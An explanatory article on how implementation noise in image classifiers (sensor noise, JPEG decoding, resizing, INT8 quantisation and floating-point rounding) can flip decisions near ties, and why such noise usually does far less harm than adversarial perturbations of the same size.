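# Implementation noise in image classifiers: how rounding, quantisation and sensor noise differ from adversarial attacks

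## What a classifier computes and where small errors enter

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "golden retriever" or "water bottle". Nearly all classifiers in use today are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. The constants in these calculations, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

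A network rarely runs exactly as it did in training. The camera and the software that opens the file differ, and the chip may store numbers with fewer digits. Implementation noise is any difference in a classifier's input or arithmetic that comes from how people build or run the system and is not meant to cause an error. Such differences are usually too small to see, yet they can change the label. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) took two photographs of a water bottle about a second apart, without touching the phone in between. MobileNetV2, a network small enough to run on phones, labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble".

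### One photograph, from sensor to label

When someone photographs a dog with a phone, the sensor measures the light falling on each point of a grid. Light arrives in discrete packets and the electronics fluctuate a little, so two exposures of a motionless scene give slightly different readings. An image signal processor, a chip or program inside the camera, then turns the readings into a viewable picture by filling in missing colour values, correcting for the lens and smoothing away grain. Manufacturers do this differently, so two phones with similar sensors can produce visibly different pictures.

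The phone next compresses the picture into a file, often a JPEG. The encoder separates brightness from colour, rewrites small blocks of pixels as mixtures of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. The rounding permanently discards detail, and the quality setting determines how much. The classifier's software then decodes the file by unpacking the bytes, adding the wave patterns back up into pixels, and converting the result to red, green and blue values. The decoding method is standard, but some libraries take arithmetic short cuts for speed, as *SysNoise* (2023) notes, so two programs can produce slightly different pixels from the same file.

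Networks expect a picture of fixed size. A common ImageNet recipe scales the photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224 by 224, which leaves 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Scaling calculates each new pixel from the original ones. One method copies the nearest original pixel, another takes a weighted average of the nearest four, and a third uses sixteen. Two libraries may implement the same method differently.

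The noise described so far alters the picture, whereas the noise described below alters the function that the computer applies to it. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The reference model, against which engineers compare the deployed one, usually does this in 32-bit floating point (FP32), which keeps about seven significant digits. The processor rounds as it goes, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order varies with the kernel, the low-level routine that carries out an operation such as a convolution on a particular chip. Quantisation saves memory and time by storing or computing the numbers much more coarsely, typically as 8-bit integers (INT8), which have 256 levels.

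The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. This keeps their order, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, and the classifier outputs that class as its decision.

### Near ties and decision flips

In the last step, the program keeps only the name of the highest-scoring class, so noise in the pipeline matters to the user only if it changes that name. How much noise this takes depends on the margin, which is the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. Researchers measure the margin in logits or in probabilities, which give different numbers for the same image.

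The table illustrates the effect with a made-up three-class classifier. Deployment shifts the logits of both photographs by the same amounts: −0.02 for golden retriever, +0.02 for cocker spaniel and +0.01 for tabby cat.

| Photograph and version | Golden retriever | Cocker spaniel | Tabby cat | Logit margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie, reference | 4.10 | 4.08 | 1.00 | 0.02 | Golden retriever |
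| Near tie, deployed | 4.08 | 4.10 | 1.01 | 0.02 | Cocker spaniel |
| Clear case, reference | 7.50 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 4.30 | Golden retriever |
| Clear case, deployed | 7.48 | 3.22 | 1.01 | 4.26 | Golden retriever |

The noise reverses the probabilities in the near tie, from 0.494 against 0.484 to 0.484 against 0.494, while the clear case stays at 0.985. If noise moves no logit by more than *e*, the leading class can lose at most *e* and any rival can gain at most *e*, so the decision can change only if the logit margin is 2*e* or less. Here *e* is 0.02, and only the first photograph has a margin below 0.04. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same condition for medical models that run across several processors, where numerical differences show up in the output only when the margin is small.

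A decision flip is an input for which the deployed version and the reference model produce different top classes, whether or not either class is correct. The first photograph in the table is an example. The flip rate is the share of test inputs that are decision flips.

Real flips look much like the invented one. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) describes a photograph to which the reference version of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, gives probability 0.14 for golden retriever and 0.12 for cocker spaniel. After conversion to INT8, the network gives 0.12 for the retriever and 0.16 for the spaniel. The winning probability can be this low because the total is shared among 1,000 classes. This photograph is the median case among the 74 swaps of this kind that the conversion produced.

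Rounding inside the chip causes far smaller errors. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives an example in which one model labels the same input "Shirt" with probability 0.50000011 on two Intel processors and "Coat" with probability 0.49999996 on an AMD processor. Another input gets "Shirt" with probability about 0.987 on all three, differing only in the eighth decimal place. Ties as close as the first must be rare among ordinary photographs, since Rane found no label changes in 7,854 of them when the conversion kept strict FP32 arithmetic.

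Geometry gives another way to see this. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. For a linear classifier, whose logit for class *i* is $w_i \cdot x + b_i$, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, write the boundary between classes *i* and *j* as

$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot x + (b_i - b_j) = 0.$$

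A linear classifier's decision boundary is a flat surface in the space of all possible pictures, while a deep network's is curved. Using a different camera or decoder changes the picture *x* and may move it across the boundary. Using a different chip or number format leaves *x* unchanged but moves the boundary.

### Three kinds of perturbation

Most research on fragile classifiers concerns adversarial examples rather than implementation noise. An adversarial example is an input altered by someone who has searched, within a set limit, for a change that makes the classifier err. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates early known instances of such attacks to 1988, and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to make these inputs for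 neural networks by following the gradient, which gives the direction of pixel changes that most affects the score.

A natural corruption is a degradation of the image, such as blur, fog or grain, produced without knowledge of the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test for these corruptions, which applies fifteen types at five strengths each.

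Three questions separate implementation noise from both.

| | Adversarial example | Natural corruption | Implementation noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what picks the perturbation? | Someone searching for an error | Weather, light or movement, or a program imitating them | The choice of camera, library, number format or chip |
| Does it depend on the model? | Yes | No | Changes to the pixels do not; changes to the arithmetic do |
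| Does it recur identically each time? | Yes, if the attacker submits the same file again | Rarely | Usually, for the same file on the same system |

The second row needs a qualification. *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), a large comparison of network designs, marks "system noise" as independent of the model. This is right for the differences it tested, which came from decoding and resizing, because a decoder produces the same pixels whichever network receives them. It is wrong for quantisation, which rounds a particular network's weights and intermediate sums, so the errors vary from one network to another. Implementation noise and attacks can therefore both depend on the model. They differ in that an attacker searches for an error that does damage, whereas nobody selects rounding errors for their effect.

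Errors also don't always repeat from one run to the next. Rane ran the reference model twice and got logits identical to the last bit, but Schlögl and colleagues report that results sometimes vary between runs even on a single platform. Sensor noise is new with every exposure. It also counts as both system noise and natural noise, because it comes from the camera's construction and ImageNet-C includes it as the grain of a photograph in poor light. JPEG compression falls into both categories too. In practice, visibility mostly separates the two, as Tang and colleagues class natural noise as perceptible to people and system noise as imperceptible.

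Between 2021 and 2023, researchers began to treat implementation noise as a separate category. Wang, Li and colleagues proposed it in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (September 2021) as a third kind of noise beside adversarial and natural noise, with a test set called ImageNet-S. *RobustART* adopted the same division that month, and *SysNoise* extended the category to layers and number formats in 2023. These three papers share authors, so their agreement on the category is not fully independent. Schlögl and colleagues studied the arithmetic separately, also in 2023, with measurements on 75 platforms. The literature on attacks still does not cover implementation noise, and Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

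### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Random noise and deliberate attack call for different definitions of robustness. Write $F(x)$ for the classifier's decision on picture $x$, $y$ for the correct label and $\delta$ for a change to the pixels. The average-case definition takes a noise distribution $N$ and asks for the probability of error:

$$\Pr_{\delta \sim N}\big[F(x+\delta) \neq y\big].$$

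Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of training methods, report the complement, the probability of a correct answer, under the name probabilistic robustness. The worst-case definition takes a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the change and asks whether an error exists anywhere within it:

$$\text{Is there a } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \text{ and } F(x+\delta) \neq y\,?$$

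The size $\|\delta\|$ is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel value. On the usual scale of 255 brightness steps, Tang and colleagues limit such attacks to half a step, two steps or eight steps.

The average-case definition gives each picture a number, while the worst-case definition gives only a yes or no. Han and colleagues describe two pictures, one where the classifier labels 99% of nearby inputs correctly and one where it labels only 1% correctly. Both fail the worst-case test because each has at least one misclassified neighbour, but random noise would rarely cause an error on the first and would almost always cause one on the second. When the noise stays within the limit, a picture fails the worst-case test if the probability of a consistent answer is below 1, no matter how far below. A classifier can therefore fail the test on nearly every picture and still be fairly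 robust to random noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) set out to explain this pattern in *Robustness of classifiers*.

The two quantities also need different measurements. To estimate the average case, a tester adds random noise to a picture many times and counts the errors. Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 noisy copies per picture before the estimate settled, even for small networks. For the worst case, the tester has to search for a change that causes an error, and a failed search does not prove that no such change exists. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of published defences that withstood weak attacks but later failed against stronger ones.

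Both formulas compare the decision with the correct label. Replacing $y$ with $F(x)$, the decision on the unaltered picture, makes them count changes of decision instead. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure the two separately, because a classifier can be consistently wrong. For implementation noise the second version is usually the relevant one, with a further adjustment. If the deployed system computes $\tilde F$ and repeats its errors exactly, then the chance of a flip on any one file is either 0 or 1, and running the file again reveals nothing new. The probability has to come from the variety of pictures:

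$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\tilde F(x_k) \neq F(x_k)\big],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for each picture whose decision differs and 0 otherwise. The same expression works for changes to pixels and for changes to arithmetic.

### Why accuracy does not reveal the flips

The usual measure of a classifier is its accuracy, the share of test images whose top class matches the correct label. A published accuracy figure generally describes one implementation, with the decoder, resizing method and number format its developers used, and doesn't measure the effects of switching to another. Measuring accuracy again on the deployed system shows only the net change, because new errors and corrected errors cancel.

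Cidon and colleagues used five phones to photograph the same pictures on a screen. Accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%. Yet for 14–17% of the pictures, at least one phone's photograph was labelled correctly and at least one other's incorrectly.

According to Rane's figures, running ResNet-50 in INT8 through ONNX Runtime, a common deployment program, lowered accuracy on 7,854 images by 0.15 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change. But 4.07% of the decisions changed, about 320 images. In 114 cases a correct label became wrong, and in 102 a wrong label became correct, for a net loss of twelve correct labels. The remaining hundred or so changed from one wrong label to another, which does not affect accuracy.

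## Why random noise does less harm than a chosen perturbation of the same size

A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, so even a tiny change to the image can point in an enormous number of directions. Very few of them lead quickly to the decision boundary. An attacker searches for the shortest path to the boundary, while a random change almost always moves nearly parallel to it. The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a linear classifier, and much of the result also applies to neural networks. It applies less well to implementation noise, because much of that noise is not random.

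### The linear case

Take two classes and let $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$ be the difference between their logits, where $w$ is the difference between their weight vectors. The classifier picks the first class when $f(x)$ is positive and the second when it is negative, so $|f(x)|$ is the logit margin. Adding a change $r$ to the picture alters $f$ by $w\cdot r$. This product can't exceed $\|w\|\,\|r\|$, where the bars stand for Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares), and it reaches that maximum only when $r$ points along $w$. The shortest step to the boundary therefore runs along $w$ and has length

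$$D = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|}.$$

A step of length $t$ in a random direction changes $f$ by $t\,\|w\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between that direction and $w$. The squared coordinates of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, and with $d$ coordinates on an equal footing each square averages $1/d$. Since $\cos\theta$ is just the coordinate along $w$, its typical size is $1/\sqrt d$. The step needed is then

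$$t = \frac{D}{|\cos\theta|} \approx \sqrt{d}\,D.$$

For an ImageNet picture, the factor $\sqrt d$ is about 388, but the step needed to reach the boundary varies a good deal between directions. Half the directions need a step of more than 575 times $D$, and about one in twenty need at most 198 times $D$.

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that $D$ is 0.5. The attacker's step changes a typical pixel value by 0.0013, a third of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, which nobody would notice. The random step is 388 times longer and changes a typical value by 0.5, half the range from black to white, which would hide the picture.

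Other linear models show the same difference. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that in linear regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class, the extra error from random perturbations vanishes as the dimension grows, but the extra error that an adversary can cause does not. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) finds that flipping half of a linear classifier's labels takes an attack of Euclidean length about $1/\sqrt d$, which shrinks as the dimension $d$ grows.

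### Rounding a picture to 8 bits

Image files usually store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, a step of $s = 1/255$ apart. Rounding to the nearest level moves a value by at most half a step. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over that range, each has variance $s^2/12$, and together they shift $f$ by a random amount with standard deviation

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{12}}\,\|w\|_2,$$

where $\|w\|_2$ is the Euclidean length again. Now let an attacker choose every error within the same half step. The best choice is $+s/2$ wherever the weight is positive and $-s/2$ wherever it is negative, or the reverse, so that all the errors push the same way. The shift becomes

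$$\frac{s}{2}\,\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The attacker's advantage is the ratio of the two shifts, $\sqrt3\,\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$. For weights that follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, this comes to $\sqrt{6d/\pi}$, or about 540.

If those weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, ordinary rounding typically shifts the logit difference by about 0.0044, while the attacker shifts it by about 2.4. Flipping a picture with a logit margin of 0.1 would require a rounding shift 23 standard deviations from the mean, but only 4% of the change the attacker is permitted. The attacker's advantage, measured as the ratio of the two shifts, depends on how evenly the classifier spreads its weights. It rises to 672 if all weights have the same magnitude and falls to $\sqrt3$ if the logit difference depends on a single pixel value.

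Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from the same limit on pixel precision. An 8-bit image discards detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should ignore any change smaller than this in every pixel. A linear classifier can't, because many small changes can add up to a large change in its score. If an attacker moves each of $n$ values by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. For fixed $\epsilon$ and $m$, this effect grows in proportion to $n$, whereas independent random errors partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with $\sqrt n$.

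The argument led to an attack, the fast gradient sign method. It calculates how the training loss (the error measure that training reduces) responds to each pixel value, then moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the worst possible perturbation of that size. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the method to a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With $\epsilon$ at a quarter of the pixel range, the error rate rose to 99%. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, gave a photograph, using an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on that network's input scale.

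"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports a test of whether random noise could replace attacks during training. A network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Training on attacked images cut this to 17.9%, but training on images with $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ added at random to each pixel only cut it to 86.2%. With noise drawn uniformly between those limits, the error rate was 90.4%. The paper's explanation is that noise with mean zero has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so most noisy training images are no harder to classify than the originals.

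### Networks with curved boundaries

Goodfellow and colleagues held that deep networks behave linearly enough for the argument to apply. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they follow one linear formula in one region of the input space and another in the next. Their algorithm finds every point where a straight line crosses from one region to another. They drew one line from a test image to its version under the fast gradient sign attack, and another to a randomly perturbed version at the same distance.

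The lines from an image in the attack direction and in a random direction both crossed many linear pieces, whereas the linear explanation, taken strictly, would put the image and its attacked version on the same piece. The attack line usually crossed more pieces than the random one, with a median ratio of 1.36 in one set of results for ordinarily trained networks. These crossings might not matter if the gradient stayed much the same, but along the attack line it differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average. In networks trained to resist attacks, the lines crossed up to five times fewer pieces, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

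These results are strong evidence against treating a network's scores as linear near a picture. But the $\sqrt d$ rule needs only a nearly flat decision boundary, which is possible even if the scores are highly nonlinear between the picture and the boundary. The rule fails if the boundary itself curves too much. In the extreme case, where the boundary is a sphere of radius $D$ centred on the picture, every direction reaches it after the same distance, so random noise does as much harm as an attack of the same size.

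Fawzi and colleagues calculated how curved the boundary between two classes can be for the rule to still hold. At each point of the boundary, they take the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. The curvature $\kappa$ is one divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls, so a flat boundary has $\kappa = 0$. Their theorem also covers cases between noise and attack, where someone searches for the shortest label-changing step within a random $m$-dimensional subspace. The search is limited to a single random direction when $m = 1$ and is an unrestricted attack when $m = d$.

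Write $D_k$ for the distance to the boundary with rival class $k$ and $\kappa_k$ for that boundary's curvature. The condition, which applies to every rival whose boundary is close enough to matter, is

$$\kappa_k D_k \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d}.$$

When it holds, the shortest step $D_m$ within the random dimensions satisfies, with high probability,

$$0.875\,\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac dm}\;D \;\le\; D_m \;\le\; 1.45\,\sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac dm}\;D.$$

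The factors $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ depend on $m$ and on the accepted risk of failure, but not on $d$. Both are close to 1 once $m$ reaches a few hundred. For a single random direction they are far apart, so the guarantee is loose. For linear classifiers with 1,000 classes and a 2% risk of failure, the guaranteed minimum distance for random noise is only 70 times the attacker's distance, although the typical figure is 388 times.

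The curvature condition is strict for a single direction ($m = 1$). On an ImageNet picture, every ball would need a radius of more than 750,000 times the distance to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure $\kappa$ reliably in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries of real networks. The boundaries were nearly flat in these slices except where the boundaries with two rival classes meet, and the theorem allows such junctions. Curvature estimates from some of the slices met the condition at $m = d/1000$, which is still far from the single-direction case.

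The evidence is stronger for intermediate cases, where the perturbation is chosen within a random set of $m$ dimensions. Such a set contains about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the length of $w$, so the search should need a step $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the minimum. Fawzi and colleagues tested this on two small networks and two ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images for each, with $m$ between a quarter and a hundredth of $d$. The measured steps averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. At $m = d/100$, the predicted step is only 10 times the minimum, so someone who controls a random 1% of the directions can still find a change that may be too small to see.

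They also tried a non-random set of dimensions, built from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The set had 228 times fewer dimensions than the picture. A mixture of these words, too faint to see, changed the picture's label to "Pineapple". The theorem does not strictly cover this case, but the result is relevant because implementation noise is often structured too.

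### Stable under noise and easy to attack

Noise tests can therefore miss a weakness that an attacker would find at once. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, calculated how badly they miss it. For a picture at distance $D$ from a flat boundary, and a random change drawn evenly from a ball of radius $R \ge D$, the probability of crossing is at most

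$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{D^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

For an ImageNet picture and a ball of radius $10D$, this is less than $10^{-300}$. It rises to about one in 3,700 at $100D$ and reaches 0.3 only when the radius approaches $388D$.

Sutton and colleagues then built a model of a whole classification task. Each class occupies a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, the two centres are a small distance apart, and a flat boundary runs halfway between them. In high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its equator, so nearly every picture is about as far from the boundary as its ball's centre is. As $d$ grows, the probability approaches 1 that the classifier labels a picture correctly, that a small chosen change flips the label, and that a random change of fixed size leaves the label unchanged, even if the random change is many times larger than the chosen one. The gradient gives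 an attacker the exact direction of the shortest path to the boundary. The researchers also extended the model to other distributions of data and to moderately uneven boundaries.

Sutton and colleagues measured the same contrast in trained networks. For each correctly classified image, they looked for the smallest successful attack along the gradient. They then tried 2,000 random changes of up to two, five or ten times that size, and counted the image as vulnerable to noise if any of these changed the decision. The three smaller data sets in the table contain images of clothing, German traffic signs and everyday objects. For these, they trained networks to tell two classes apart, and the figures are medians over several pairs of classes. All results are for test images.

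| Data set | Numbers per picture | Images open to attack | Of these, flipped by noise up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

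The figures in the last column fall from around 40% on small pictures to about 2% on ImageNet, which is consistent with an effect of dimension, though the networks and tasks also differ. The high figures are partly due to the lenient counting. In the two examples Sutton and colleagues show, only 4.15% of the random changes to a picture of a cat and 0.2% of those to a picture of an aeroplane altered the label.

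Even so, noise did more harm to the small pictures than a flat boundary would produce. For CIFAR-10, with noise ten times the size of the attack, the formula gives at most one flip in ten million attempts. Curved boundaries may explain some of the difference. The attack may explain some too, because it tried only one direction per image and could have overestimated the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were 60% of the estimate, a flat boundary would give roughly even odds of at least one flip in 2,000 attempts.

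The protection against noise also depends on a gap between the classes. Sutton and colleagues studied a second model in which each class fills half a ball, with the flat faces turned towards each other. If there is a gap between the faces, random flips become rare as the dimension $d$ grows. If the faces touch, the probability of a flip settles at a value above zero, because typical pictures lie closer to the boundary as $d$ grows, at distances of around $1/\sqrt d$, and a random change of fixed size still carries some of them across. These pictures correspond to the near ties in the previous section, and they are the ones whose labels random implementation noise flips.

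### Noise and attack as two views of one error set

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that random noise and adversarial attacks reveal different properties of the same error set, meaning all the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A noise test estimates how much of the space around a picture the error set fills, and an attack estimates the distance from the picture to the nearest point in that set.

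For a flat boundary, either quantity determines the other. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value shifts $f$ by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$. It therefore causes an error with probability $\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Solving for the distance gives the formula of Ford and colleagues:

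$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original picture, whatever the picture's dimension. But the length of the noise grows with dimension. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error.

Removing nearby errors therefore requires an extremely low error rate in noise. A classifier with a flat boundary must misclassify no more than about three in ten million noisy copies of an input at $\sigma = 0.1$ to keep every error at least 0.5 away from that input. A tester who tries 1,000 copies and sees no failures can be fairly sure only that the error rate is below 0.3%, so an adversarial example could still exist at a distance of 0.28.

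Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used a strong attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. The largest departure was in a network trained against attacks, where errors were farther away than predicted. They also describe a clear exception, a network for handwritten digits. Training it against attacks made small perturbations less harmful but did not improve its results in noise.

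One ImageNet example shows how rough the prediction can be for a single picture. At $\sigma = 0.08$, the classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle", which implies a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at the poodle class found one at 0.189, and an attack that could use any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

Another result holds for error sets of any shape. If Gaussian noise around a picture causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This distance is measured from the noisy copies, so the theorem does not place an error near the clean photograph. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats high-dimensional arguments of this type as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible. Real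 photographs may occupy a much more structured region than the spheres and Gaussian clouds of the theorems. Measurements in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also suggest that pixel count is not the only dimension that matters. Among ImageNet models from a public collection of robust networks, those that withstood attacks better assigned each class to a region with fewer effective dimensions.

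Random noise and chosen perturbations share an error set, but they are not equally harmful. In the CIFAR-10 example, noise of length 5.54 causes an error one time in a hundred, while the right change of length 0.23 causes one every time. By the same formula, rounding to 8 bits, which has a standard deviation of 0.0011 per pixel value, changes the classification more than 1% of the time only if the boundary is closer than about 0.0026. Even the panda's error, at a distance of 0.024, is about 21 standard deviations away.

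### Why implementation noise need not act like a random direction

All these calculations assume that the noise is statistically independent of both the picture and the network. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines a random perturbation by this independence. Much implementation noise doesn't meet the definition, because decoding and resizing errors depend on the picture's content, and quantisation errors depend on the network's weights.

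For a linear classifier, an error $e$ shifts the score by $\|w\|\,\|e\|\cos\theta$, so its effect depends on the angle $\theta$ between $e$ and $w$ as well as on its size. A random error in an ImageNet picture has a typical cosine of 1/388, or 0.0026, while a perfect attack has a cosine of 1. An error with a cosine of 0.05 is nearly perpendicular to $w$, at 87 degrees, but it shifts the score 19 times as far as a typical random error of the same length.

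A small bias can produce such an alignment. For example, software that always rounds pixel values down makes each one half a step too dark on average. If the weights in the rounding example had a mean of 0.001 instead of zero, with the same standard deviation of 0.01, this bias would shift the logit difference by about 0.3. That is nearly 70 times the standard deviation from ordinary rounding, and an eighth of the shift an attacker could achieve by changing each value by up to half a step. If the weights average zero, most of the bias's effect cancels. Ordinary rounding can also be biased in places, because every pixel in a patch of perfectly even colour rounds the same way.

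Errors can also be concentrated in particular parts of a picture. Differences between resizing methods, for example, are largest at edges, as a later section shows. If a network relies heavily on edges to recognise objects, its large weights will tend to fall where the errors are large. This removes some of the protection that comes from spreading errors over the whole picture, though the shift will be large only if the signs of the weights and errors also agree. The result of Fawzi and colleagues implies that errors confined to a random 1% of the directions could in the worst case have a tenth of the effect of an unrestricted attack of the same length, compared with 1/388 for a typical random error.

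Deterministic errors create a further risk because they may follow the same pattern in many pictures. In Sutton and colleagues' two-ball model, a change that pushes one picture well past the boundary will, in high dimensions, push nearly every other picture of that class across it too. A decoder whose errors happened to point in that direction would affect a whole class. Sutton and colleagues also note earlier experiments in which ordinary image transformations undid adversarial examples. Their theory predicts that random noise would seldom do this, so they infer that natural changes affect classifiers differently from random ones.

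Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained with Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs whose public version consists of JPEG files that were compressed after the corruption was added. On pictures with the strongest Gaussian noise, the network's accuracy was 57% when the noise was added in memory and 10% on the JPEG files. Its classification of one picture changed from "space shuttle", with a probability of 99%, to "submarine", with 52%, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

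These pictures already contained heavy artificial noise, so the drop does not show how much compression harms ordinary photographs. The damage also depended on the network. Compression lowered the noise-trained network's average accuracy across all five strengths of Gaussian noise from 67.5% to 40.3%. The average for an ordinarily trained network of the same design fell only from 40.3% to 36.6%.

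## Sensor noise and differences between cameras

A photograph contains errors before a classifier processes it. Some are random and come from the light and the electronics, while others come from how a particular camera turns its readings into a picture. The calculations in the previous section mostly assumed independent noise in every pixel value, which describes a sensor's raw readings fairly well but not the finished picture.

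### From photons to pixel values

The number of photons, or packets of light, that reach a pixel varies between exposures. It follows a Poisson distribution, so its variance equals its mean. Engineers call this variation shot noise, and according to *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020), even a perfect sensor could not avoid it.

A pixel that collects 100 photons on average typically varies by $\sqrt{100} = 10$ photons between exposures, or about 10% of its brightness, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. At 10,000 photons, the typical variation is 100 photons, or 1%, and the ratio is 100. Bright areas therefore look cleaner than dark ones, even though they contain more noise in absolute terms.

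The electronics that read out the sensor add an error of their own, called read noise. Engineers usually treat it as Gaussian, with the same spread at every brightness. Together the two sources form the Poisson-Gaussian model, which *FBI-Denoiser* (2021) writes for pixel $i$ as

$$Y_i = \alpha P_i + N_i,\qquad P_i \sim \text{Poisson}(x_i),\qquad N_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here $x_i$ is the expected photon count, $\alpha$ is the gain that converts photons into output units, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the read noise. The reading has mean $\alpha x_i$ and variance $\alpha^2 x_i + \sigma^2$, so its signal-to-noise ratio is

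$$\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{x_i + (\sigma/\alpha)^2}}.$$

Read noise matters mainly in deep shadow and dim light. If it is equivalent to five photons, it lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 3.2 to 1.7 at ten photons, from 10 to 8.9 at 100, and only from 100 to 99.9 at 10,000.

The Gaussian part is an approximation. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model* found that real read noise produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian would. Its model also includes a separate error that is the same for every pixel in a row.

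A converter then rounds the voltage to a whole number, typically with 10 or 14 bits according to *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* (2021). If white corresponds to 10,000 photons, one step is about ten photons at 10 bits and 0.6 at 14 bits. Even rounding to 10 bits adds an error of only about three photons, compared with shot noise of ten photons in a pixel that collects 100.

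Impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values that have little to do with the light reaching them. Hendrycks and Dietterich give bit errors as one cause. A faulty pixel stuck at black or white looks the same in a single picture, but it stays in the same place in every picture the camera takes.

### How the camera's processing correlates the noise

Each pixel of a typical sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter and records only that colour. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) explains that the noise in one pixel is nearly unrelated to the noise in its neighbours at this stage. The camera then fills in each pixel's two missing colours from nearby pixels, a step called demosaicing, so one noisy reading affects several pixels and all three colours.

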